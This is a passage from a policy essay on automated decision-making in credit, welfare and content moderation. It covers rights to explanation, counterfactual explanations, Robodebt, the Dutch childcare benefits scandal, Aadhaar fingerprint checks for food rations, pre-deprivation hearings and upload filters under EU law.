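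In September the data protection authority went further, in a case where an energy supplier had turned a customer away because of an automated rating by the agency KSV1870. According to noyb (2025), which ran the case, the authority found the rating unlawful, ordered both companies to explain themselves, and forbade KSV1870 from rating this customer the same way again without consent. The ban binds future decisions, but only about this customer, and it is based more on the prohibition in Article 22 than on the right to an explanation.

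Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited that right. In June 2026 it ruled on the case of a man who had asked an agency for an explanation in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A lower court had thought it enough that such a score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed, because nobody had established that the score had led to an actual decision affecting him.

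CK could meet this test, since she knew who had refused her and why. A customer who never sees an option to pay by instalments may not know that anyone has made a decision. The test also means that people can't find out what would count against them by using the right before they apply.

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given EU consumers a broader right in credit since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if software doesn't decide alone. Consumers can get an explanation, human intervention, and a review of the decision, but they have to request them, and a refusal stands while the lender reviews it.

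### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for much longer. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must state their principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal one. The official commentary, which the trade association CDIA quotes, requires the actual reasons even when an applicant might not see how they relate to repaying a loan.

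The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) twice applied this duty to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders who based credit decisions on complex algorithms had to give specific reasons, even if the model made them hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not tick a reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

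The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons, such as lower compliance costs, and left open whether some of the guidance will return. Meanwhile, it will give low priority to enforcement against firms that depart from the guidance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the duty in the Act itself remains. A lender that gives vague reasons therefore still breaks the law, but the bureau is less likely to act against it.

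Other regulators have not filled the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets objects that this framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

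### A true explanation that leaves out the rule

Suppose Ruth's bank lends to anyone with at least 380 points, and calculates them like this:

score = 400 + *i*/10 − 2*u* − 40*n*

Here *i* is monthly income in pounds and *u* is the percentage of her credit card limit that she has used. The last term, *n*, is 1 if she lives in a neighbourhood on the bank's list and 0 if she doesn't. Ruth earns £1,500, owes £1,400 on a card with a £2,000 limit, and lives in a listed neighbourhood, so her score is

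400 + 150 − 140 − 40 = 370

and the bank refuses her.

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) defines it as the profile *x′* closest to the applicant's own profile *x* that the model would approve:

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *τ*

where *f* is the score and *τ* the cutoff. Ruth needs 10 more points. She could get them by earning another £100 every month, or by paying £100 off her card once, which would lower her use of the limit from 70% to 65%. The single payment is cheaper. The bank therefore tells her that it would have lent to her if she had owed £100 less.

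The explanation is true, and Ruth can understand it. It probably also follows the CJEU's suggestion. But it doesn't mention the list of neighbourhoods. Somebody across the street with the same income and debt, in a neighbourhood that isn't on the list, scores 410 and gets the loan. That person could owe up to £1,700 on the card and still pass, while Ruth has to stay at or below £1,300.

The omission is understandable because applicants need advice they can act on. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) limits the search to a set of actions for this reason. But the things people can't easily change, such as where they live, or can't change at all, are often the ones that matter most in a discrimination case.

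An American notice is more likely to mention the neighbourhood, but it might not. The official commentary accepts at least two ways of picking the principal reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people at or slightly above the cutoff, or compared with all applicants. With some invented averages, Ruth's points look like this:

| Factor | Ruth | Average just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants |
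|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| Card debt | −140 | −160 | −100 |
| Neighbourhood | −40 | −5 | −8 |
| Total, including the basic 400 | 370 | 385 | 492 |

Ruth has the same income as the people who only just passed and less card debt, so compared with them she loses points only on her neighbourhood. Compared with all applicants, she loses 50 points on income, 40 on card debt and 32 on her neighbourhood, so a bank that gave only the two largest reasons would leave the neighbourhood out.

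The same thing happens with real data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains low scores in a dataset on home equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO. When the paper compared an applicant with successful applicants whose records of late payment were more alike, heavy use of revolving credit became the leading reason for the low score, even though the model and the applicant's record hadn't changed.

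### Whether applicants can change the outcome

Ruth could pay off £100 and apply again. If the bank has since raised its cutoff or retrained its model, it may refuse her again, because the explanation described the old model and didn't commit the bank to any future decision.

An explanation would give her much more control if it worked as an offer. The bank could be required to lend to anyone who made the stated change within three months and whose application was otherwise no worse. A gate could enforce this, since it would only have to compare two applications. Banks would fairly object that interest rates and their own finances can change in three months, but they already hold some mortgage offers open for that long. Neither the CJEU's rulings nor the American duty to give reasons requires anything like this.

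Ruth also may not have £100. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) distinguishes a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the data that would alter the result, from recourse, which is what the applicant can do. Researchers usually estimate the effort recourse takes from stored applications, by measuring how many entries would have to change and by how much. Those measurements can't show whether people behind with the rent manage to make the changes. And if Ruth borrowed the £100 from her sister, she would pass without being any more likely to repay, which is one legitimate reason for lenders to keep their formulas secret.

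Reasons are more useful when the data are wrong. If the bureau had mixed up Ruth's debts with another Hale's, a letter citing card debt would alert her. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. Correcting data seems the best case for explanation as a form of control, because Ruth doesn't need to understand the model to see that a debt isn't hers, though she still has to apply again.

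### What regulators can learn from reasons

Lawmakers intended the American notices partly to prevent discrimination. A lender who refuses a woman because of her sex has to admit it or lie in writing, and both are risky. *Navigating Disagreement* observes that this deterrent works mainly against direct disparate treatment.

Explanations work less well against proxies for unlawful criteria. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant who is told that her rental history is too short has been given a true reason, but she has no way of telling whether that requirement mostly excludes people of her ethnicity.

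Finding that out requires comparing many applicants. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches people with similar merits from different demographic groups and tests whether the explanations for their results are consistent. A regulator who did this at Ruth's bank would soon notice the people across the street, but would notice them just as quickly by comparing who got loans, without reading any explanations. The regulator needs the bank's files, which a duty to write to individual applicants doesn't provide.

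European enforcement so far fits this. Datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated credit card refusals. The regulator penalised the inadequate explanations, not a pattern that explanations had revealed. Individual requests can still lead to something bigger, as the French Uber drivers' requests did.

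Even a complete explanation wouldn't establish that a refusal was right. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany who show that, for mathematical reasons, a person can't use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about her was wrong. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should require justification instead. Ruth's bank could explain that it took off 40 points for her neighbourhood. To justify the deduction, it would need evidence that her neighbours repay less often than people with similar finances elsewhere, and a reason why that should count against her.

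### Whether the duty limits which models lenders use

If a bank is barred from using a model whose refusals it can't explain, the duty to give reasons takes effect before Ruth applies, and it protects people who never ask for an explanation. The CFPB's guidance seemed to have this effect. Mondaq's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, read it as requiring explainable AI. The CJEU's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse suggests the same effect.

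Lenders can get around this by keeping the complicated model and adding a second program that works out reasons for each result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* does this for gradient-boosted models, which add together the results of so many small decision trees that nobody could follow them by hand. If courts accept these reasons, the duty rules out very few models.

There isn't much evidence that lenders have given up a model because of the duty. American lenders have long used scorecards, in which anyone can add up the points, but they may do so because scorecards are cheap and predict fairly well. SCHUFA has planned a new score that consumers should find easier to understand, according to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*. The litigation may have encouraged this, but a company whose scores affect so many people has other reasons to make them understandable.

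The duty would limit lenders more if someone outside the bank had to test the explanations before the bank could use the model. The tester could take 1,000 refused applications, make exactly the changes the explanations recommend, and count how many the model then approves. If it approved only 600, the bank would have to fix the explanations or choose another model. The tester could also change one entry at a time, including those applicants can't change. Changing Ruth's neighbourhood would raise her score by 40 points and expose the list.

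Such a test needs access to the model but not to its formula, so trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it was in CK's case. The test would still miss a proxy spread across several entries, such as rent, job and time at an address.

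## Welfare and identity, and whether later correction repairs the harm

When her agency wrongly stops Ruth Hale's benefit, she loses money she was already living on, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses her a loan usually leaves her where she was before she applied. If the agency could later put her exactly where she would have been without the mistake, preventing it wouldn't matter much, and tribunals and auditors would be enough oversight.

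### What arrears leave out

Money does put some mistakes right. A tax office that takes £400 too much from a surgeon and returns it with interest nine months later has probably done her no harm. Ruth would have to find the missing £400 somewhere else. In Britain a payday lender may charge up to 0.8% a day until the charges equal the sum borrowed, which takes

1 / 0.008 = 125 days

That is about 18 weeks, and the average social security appeal takes 37. If Ruth borrowed £400 on those terms and couldn't repay it until she won, she would owe £800 and receive £400.

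The agency could compensate her for the interest. But if nobody will lend to her and her landlord evicts her, paying the arrears won't get her flat back from the next tenant. Harm is irreversible when nothing the operator does later can restore the person's position, and people who live from one payment to the next reach that point much sooner than people with savings. This is a problem for an agency because its records show the size of each payment but rarely what depends on it.

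Harm that money could repair also lasts if nobody finds the mistake, or if the people who find it can't make the operator act, and both happened in Australia.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The welfare department took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she hadn't under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment.

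Take an invented student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then nothing for the other half, when she claimed a benefit. She reported all of this correctly. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Her yearly pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would calculate a debt of

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

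although she owes nothing. The method works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the royal commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation that it suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The student could have cleared her name with payslips, but the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and few people keep payslips that long. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. The department had markers on some vulnerable people's files that should have kept them out of the scheme, but the markers often lapsed.

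*Accountability and justice*, which called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and those who did often won. Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts had no legal force. According to the Goulburn Post, he held that claimants didn't have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was not strong enough evidence.

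His rulings applied only to the people who had appealed. According to Carney (2023) in *The Automated Welfare State*, outside tribunals corrected 0.05% of robodebts, or one in 2,000. Appealing takes confidence and time, and someone who receives an official demand based on tax records may well assume she owes the money.

The government lost more than 200 cases without appealing. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions become public. By not appealing, the department kept the rulings from becoming public and "felt free to reject the reasoning", as the royal commission put it, quoted in The Canberra Times. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

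The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could examine the whole scheme and did so in early 2017. The department paused the scheme that January. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. But the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The royal commission found that officials first withheld this advice and later handed it over, falsely explaining that the proposal had since changed. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had engaged in corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the plan for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated, and referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible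 in a criminal trial.

Courts came closest to binding the department, but for a while it could avoid their rulings. When a claimant brought a test case, the government waived her debt, which ended the case. Carney thinks it could have ended the next one, brought by Deanna Amato, the same way if it hadn't refused to pay interest. Waiving a debt is about as complete a correction as one claimant can get, but here it kept a judge from ruling on everyone else's debts. In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process didn't comply with the law, and the government conceded the Amato case that November.

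The scheme might have ended more than two years earlier if the law had given the department 28 days after losing a case either to appeal in public or to stop raising debts by the same method. Carney's rulings would then have protected people who had never heard of the tribunal. The royal commission recommended a more limited remedy, a system for publishing important rulings and bringing them to officials' attention. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now urges every agency to learn from the cases it loses, but agencies can ignore this advice.

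### What the settlements repaired

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The New Daily (2023) values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, while Carney refers to a A$1.8 billion catastrophe. The figures seem to differ mainly in how the cancelled debts are counted. Under either figure, most of the total was money the government returned or stopped demanding. The new money was A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people the government had pursued. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

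The correction of Robodebt was thorough by the standards of public administration. Most people got their money back, and a royal commission established what had happened. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeats the commission report's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". But the second settlement came ten years after the scheme began, and the commission also heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

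### The Dutch parents

In the Netherlands, parents receive childcare benefit in advance and the tax authority settles the account later. From about 2005 to 2019 the authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because a signature was missing or they couldn't show they had paid a small part of the childcare bill. It then demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A risk model selected some of the applications that staff examined, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

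Independent review doesn't help when the reviewer reads the law as harshly as the operator does. Unlike most Robodebt victims, some of these parents reached the country's highest administrative court, but they lost. The court upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019, a few months before another court stopped SyRI.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000, far more generous than the Australian settlement, but the authorities have to decide who qualifies. Almost 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 more than 40,000 had been accepted. The authorities were still assessing claims for larger losses about five years after promising the money. A parent whose business or marriage failed in 2012 has to use records from more than a decade ago to show how much the debt contributed to the failure.

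Compensation also can't return years of family life. Statistics Netherlands found that authorities had placed about 2,000 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2021. When it compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more common. That is reassuring about the average, but it can't show what the debts did to any particular family.

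### When an identity check fails

People could at least dispute the claims made under Robodebt and by the Dutch tax authority. An identity check comes before any such claim. If a computer can't match Ruth to her record, nobody asks whether she lives in Britain or what she earns. She may also need the same record to deal with her bank, doctor or employer.

In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration wrongly recorded Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old in Seattle, as dead. As Danny Westneat reported in The Seattle Times, Johnson's pension stopped, $5,201 of earlier payments was removed from his bank account, his health insurance ended, and his credit record listed him as deceased. He had to go to a government office and wait for hours to show that he was alive. The bank and the insurer had acted on the government's records, so correcting their records one at a time would not have worked while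 the source was still wrong.

An operator can also cause this on purpose. In April 2025 the Trump administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the same death records, which cut them off from lawful work and many financial services. According to the Associated Press, the aim was to push them to leave the country.

Most identity failures are less dramatic, such as a fingerprint reader that doesn't recognise a finger. Suppose that a reader rejects genuine people 2% of the time and that everybody needs it once a month. If the failures are random, the chance that a person fails at least once in a year is

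1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

and nearly all of them get through the next time they try. But if the failures fall on the same 2% of people every month, perhaps because manual work has worn down their fingerprints, those people get nothing all year. The reader's failure rate is 2% in both cases, so an agency that looks only at the average can't tell a nuisance from a disaster.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

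Aadhaar is India's national identity system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The state of Jharkhand began using it in the shops that distribute subsidised food. Someone first has to link the household's ration card to an Aadhaar number. At the shop, a customer puts a finger on a reader, which sends the print to a central database, and the shopkeeper is supposed to hand over the grain only if the prints match.

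The government wanted to reduce leakage, meaning food it pays for that never reaches the people entitled to it. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested whether the readers did this. They worked with the state to randomise when the readers were introduced across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Shops in 87 subdistricts started using the readers early, and shops in the other 45 started later. They then compared what households in the two groups received.

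The readers alone didn't reduce leakage, and they made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10% less food than similar households elsewhere.

This is a poor result for a binding check, probably because few dealers were inventing customers. A dealer could instead scan a real customer's fingerprint, record the full ration, and give her less. The fingerprint reader confirmed her identity but not how much grain she took home, so it blocked some honest people without preventing the main kind of theft.

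In mid-2017 the state also began using the readers' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the food that people received, because some dealers had already sold the missing grain and passed the shortage on to their customers. The researchers estimate that beneficiaries bore 22% of the fall in government spending in the subdistricts that had started early and 34% in the others. This part of the study is weaker evidence because the state applied the policy everywhere at once, so the researchers could compare the results only with earlier months.

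Replacing a month's grain later doesn't feed a household during the month it went without, so the state would do better not to let a failed identity match alone block the ration. The shopkeeper could hand over the grain and record the failure, and an inspector could visit households that fail repeatedly. A few people would cheat, but the check had caught so little fraud that the state would lose little by letting them through.

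### A hearing before the money stops

American welfare law has had an older kind of binding check since 1970. New York City used to give claimants seven days' notice before it ended their benefits. They could object in writing, but could speak to an independent official only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that this was unconstitutional for people who depended on welfare. The city had to give them a hearing first, where they could speak in person, bring a lawyer and question the witnesses against them. The official who decided the case had to give reasons and could not have taken part in the original decision.

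Justice Brennan based his opinion in *Goldberg* on irreversible harm. A claimant who loses his benefit during a dispute, he wrote, may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The claimant also has to look for food and money just when he needs to prepare his case. Under *Goldberg*, payments continue until the hearing is over, so the agency can't stop them unless the hearing official agrees.

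Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. It weighed three things: what the claimant stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Put as arithmetic, the government owes a claimant the safeguard if

fall in the chance of a mistake × harm from a mistake > cost of the safeguard

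The majority thought the harm was smaller for disability benefits because people didn't have to be poor to receive them, and because those who later won their cases would get back pay. Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after George Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to creditors, and had to sleep in one bed. The test is sensible, but its result depends on who estimates the harm.

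### What waiting costs

Hearings cost money, and so do payments to people who turn out not to qualify. Suppose ten claimants on £100 a week ask for a hearing, each hearing costs £200, and the agency never recovers what it pays the losing claimants while they wait.

| Honest claimants among the ten | Wait for a hearing | Cost to the agency | Cost per honest claimant protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 weeks | £3,600 | £600 |
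| 6 | 37 weeks | £16,800 | £2,800 |
| 1 | 4 weeks | £5,600 | £5,600 |
| 1 | 37 weeks | £35,300 | £35,300 |

British tribunals currently decide 60% of social security appeals for the claimant, which is similar to the first two rows. If claimants were paid until their hearing, though, more people with hopeless cases would appeal. Quick hearings help with this too, because four extra weeks of payments are much less tempting than 37. People usually argue for paying claimants while they wait because tribunals are slow, but the delay also makes paying them expensive.

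Justice Black argued in his *Goldberg* dissent that if an agency can't easily stop a payment, it will investigate people exhaustively before starting one, and the desperately poor will wait longer for their first cheque. Protecting Ruth could therefore hurt someone who isn't yet receiving benefits.

Britain made that first stage easier during the pandemic, when officials relaxed their checks to pay people quickly, and fraud and error rose sharply. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Welfare trends report* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to people who made new claims in that period. Overpayments of Universal Credit peaked at 14.7% of spending in 2021–22 and have since fallen to 8.5%, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Paying quickly was probably still right when millions of people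 had just lost their income, but it cost billions of pounds.

The agency's losses can be irreversible as well. An impostor who obtains an advance under a false name will disappear with the money, whereas an agency that overpays Ruth for four weeks can usually deduct the excess from her later payments. This favours checking before starting a new payment and waiting before stopping an existing one. The Department for Work and Pensions made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. It calculates that its model finds risky requests about three times as well as random selection does. A median extra wait of one day seems reasonable for that improvement, as long as someone without food can get help the same day.

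Officials' mistakes, as well as fraud, lead to incorrect payments. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a report by MPs, these mistakes caused £1.0 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25, so claimants as a group lost more from them than they gained.

### Britain's test of a model that chooses whom to review

The department is now testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Four weeks before that report, a minister told an MP that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). The report and the minister's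 answer can both be true, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and needn't start from a suspicion of fraud. The difference may seem small to a claimant who has to send in bank statements and can lose her payments if she doesn't.

There is a good case for choosing more carefully which claims to review. The department carried out 1.15 million of these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, and saved £581 million, or about £500 per review. But in 2024–25 only 20% of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, compared with the 24% it had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). At that rate, the department has to review 400,000 people with correct claims to find 100,000 incorrect ones. If a model raised the rate to 40%, it would have to review only 150,000 people with correct claims to find the same number.

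The department could also use a better model to review just as many people as before and find more errors. Claimants would then not benefit, and a model that learned from past reviews might keep selecting the same kinds of people. The advances model at least has a randomly chosen control group, so officials can measure how much the model adds. A control group would be valuable here too, especially if the department published the results. The minister's answer in October gave no breakdown of outcomes by protected characteristic, although the MP had asked for one.

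A review can do harm even when no payment stops. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They raised significant questions about whether the process could stay fair. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant in Bristol, whom it calls Jane, who has a history of suicidal thoughts. She attempted to take her own life during a review that began in August 2024. The department started another less than three months after that one ended, apologised, and restarted it in March 2026. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints about how the department had treated her. She was awarded £250 for the first, and £100 was recommended for the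 second. There is no suggestion that a model selected her for review.

The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. Jane's spring review ended on 20 May, and the next began on 12 November, eight days too soon. A gate enforcing that rule would have blocked both early reviews. It couldn't have dealt with her requests to speak to the department's welfare team, which the department ignored several times, because somebody had to ring her back.

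## Speech and the case against stopping things in advance

Suppose Ruth Hale again lives in Utrecht, since much of the relevant law is European. She films herself reading the letter that stopped her benefit, adds a clip of a minister's television interview, and posts the video on Thursday evening so that people will see it before a protest on Saturday. The platform's software could refuse to publish the video, or publish it and then take it down.

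A check could come before either step. A publication check holds Ruth's video until a program or a person approves it, while a removal check holds the platform's decision to take the video down.

| | Publication check | Removal check |
|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Ruth's video | The platform's removal of it |
| If the check wrongly refuses | A lawful video never appears | A harmful video stays up |
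| If the check breaks and fails closed | Nobody can post | The platform can't take anything down |

The outside office's role in Ruth's case was like a removal check, because the agency couldn't stop her money until the office agreed. Under a publication check, she would have no audience until somebody agreed to let her have one.

### Why lawyers distrust prior restraint

Prior restraint means stopping people from publishing something, rather than punishing them for it afterwards. English printers needed a licence until 1695. The jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as freedom from prior restraint, and thought the state could still punish a printer for what he had published. He considered oversight after the fact the proper way to deal with speech, though it does little for a claimant who can't pay her rent.

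One reason to oppose censorship before publication is that readers can't judge a censor's decision if they never see what he refused. When a court punishes a writer for a published article, people can read the article and decide whether the court was right. Censoring an article also takes less effort than prosecuting its writer, because a censor can block it by doing nothing and doesn't have to prove a case. Even a short delay can make news less useful. In June 1971 the American government got the courts to stop The New York Times from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspaper won in the Supreme Court, but publication was held up for about two weeks, even though the courts moved unusually fast.

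European human rights law allows prior restraint only within strict legal limits. Judges developed these rules for governments, so a private platform that refuses Ruth's video under its own terms isn't a censor in this sense, though the result may look the same to her. It is harder to say whether the platform's refusal counts as prior restraint when a law leaves it little choice.

### The ruling on upload filters

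Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes video and file-sharing sites liable when their users upload copyrighted work without permission. A site can escape liability if it has tried to get a licence, takes down copies when the owner complains, and makes its "best efforts" to keep out works that owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down this last duty, because a site could fulfil it only by checking uploads before anyone saw them.

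In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed with Poland that the duty in effect required automatic filters. The EU institutions denied that the duty restricted speech, but at the hearing neither they nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to such filters. The court therefore treated filtering as a limit on users' freedom of expression and held the EU legislature responsible for it, even though private companies would run the filters.

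They upheld the directive anyway. Poland would have left sites only the duties to seek licences and act on complaints, which the judges thought would restrict speech less but also protect copyright less well. They relied heavily on the directive's safeguards:

- Sites must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody.
- They only have to look for works that the owners have told them about.
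- They don't have to block anything if they would need to make their own assessment to find out whether it was unlawful.
- Users can complain and have a person review the decision, and can also go to an out-of-court body or a judge.

The judges repeated from an earlier case that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression. The directive requires platforms only to make their best efforts against infringing uploads, but they must actually keep lawful uploads available. A filter that cannot avoid mistakes should therefore let infringing copies through rather than block lawful uploads.

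The companies have the opposite incentive. A site may have to pay the studio if it lets through a pirated film, but it loses only one video if it blocks Ruth. EFF, an American digital rights group, expects the legal risk to make platforms rely on error-prone filters. It's unclear how good a filter has to be to distinguish "adequately". COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, notes that the Court's adviser proposed criteria for deciding when a site must presume that an upload is lawful, but the judges gave none.

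Software can recognise the minister's interview in Ruth's video by comparing it with the broadcaster's copy. It takes judgement to tell whether she is quoting the interview to criticise it, just as it does to apply the open-ended standards that gates can't enforce in welfare. If the filter blocks every match, she can complain, and the site must deal with her complaint "without undue delay", which could easily mean Monday. Poland had warned that lawful material might lose all its interest before anyone was allowed to see it.

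### How an accurate filter blocks mostly lawful posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 5,000 are unlawful. Its filter is right about 98% of posts of either kind. It then blocks

0.98 × 5,000 = 4,900 unlawful posts

0.02 × 995,000 = 19,900 lawful posts

Four out of five blocked posts are lawful, because there are so many more lawful posts to make mistakes about. In general, if *v* is the share of posts that are unlawful, *s* the share of unlawful posts that the filter catches, and *f* the share of lawful posts that it wrongly blocks, then

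lawful share of blocked posts = *f*(1 − *v*) / (*f*(1 − *v*) + *sv*)

Keeping *s* at 98% gives these results for a million posts:

| Unlawful posts | Lawful posts wrongly blocked | Unlawful posts blocked | Lawful posts blocked | Lawful share of blocked posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 98,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 4,900 | 19,900 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4,900 | 995 | 17% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 490 | 1,000 | 67% |

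The filter in the last row is twenty times less likely to block a lawful post than the one in the first row, but most of what it blocks is lawful because the posts it is meant to catch are much rarer. A buyer therefore can't judge a filter advertised as "98% accurate" without also knowing how common the unlawful posts are. The platform can reduce *f* by blocking only posts that the software rates as very likely to be unlawful, but it will then usually miss more unlawful posts.

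Real platforms can do much better than this and still make many mistakes. Between July and September 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide, about 0.7% of uploads, and later reinstated almost 9 million of them, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The reinstated videos were 4.4% of removals but only about 0.03% of uploads, so a system can be right about 99.97% of acceptable videos and still wrongly remove millions in three months. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since TikTok can't reinstate a video unless someone notices the error.

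Millet News' *TikTok removes more than 189M videos from platform in Q2* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the videos TikTok removed that spring had no views. TikTok counts these as removals, but removing a video before anyone has watched it has the same effect as refusing to publish it.

### What users can do after a removal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users several ways to challenge a removal. If the platform took down Ruth's video, she could go through these stages:

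1. The platform sends her a statement of reasons, which must identify the law or the term of service that it relied on, as the European Commission explains.
2. She complains to the platform. She has at least six months to do so and pays nothing, under Article 20, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform can't leave the decision entirely to software, according to a parliamentary question, the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.
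3. She takes the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. It has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a complex case, according to the Czech regulator, CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

She can also sue at any time. But no stage delays the removal, so the video stays down while she argues. The out-of-court bodies can't make the platform restore it afterwards, because Article 21 denies them "the power to impose a binding settlement" and requires only that both sides engage in good faith.

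Users can follow the same procedure to complain that a platform has left somebody else's post up. Many do, so figures for "appeals" often combine requests to restore a user's own posts with requests to remove other people's.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

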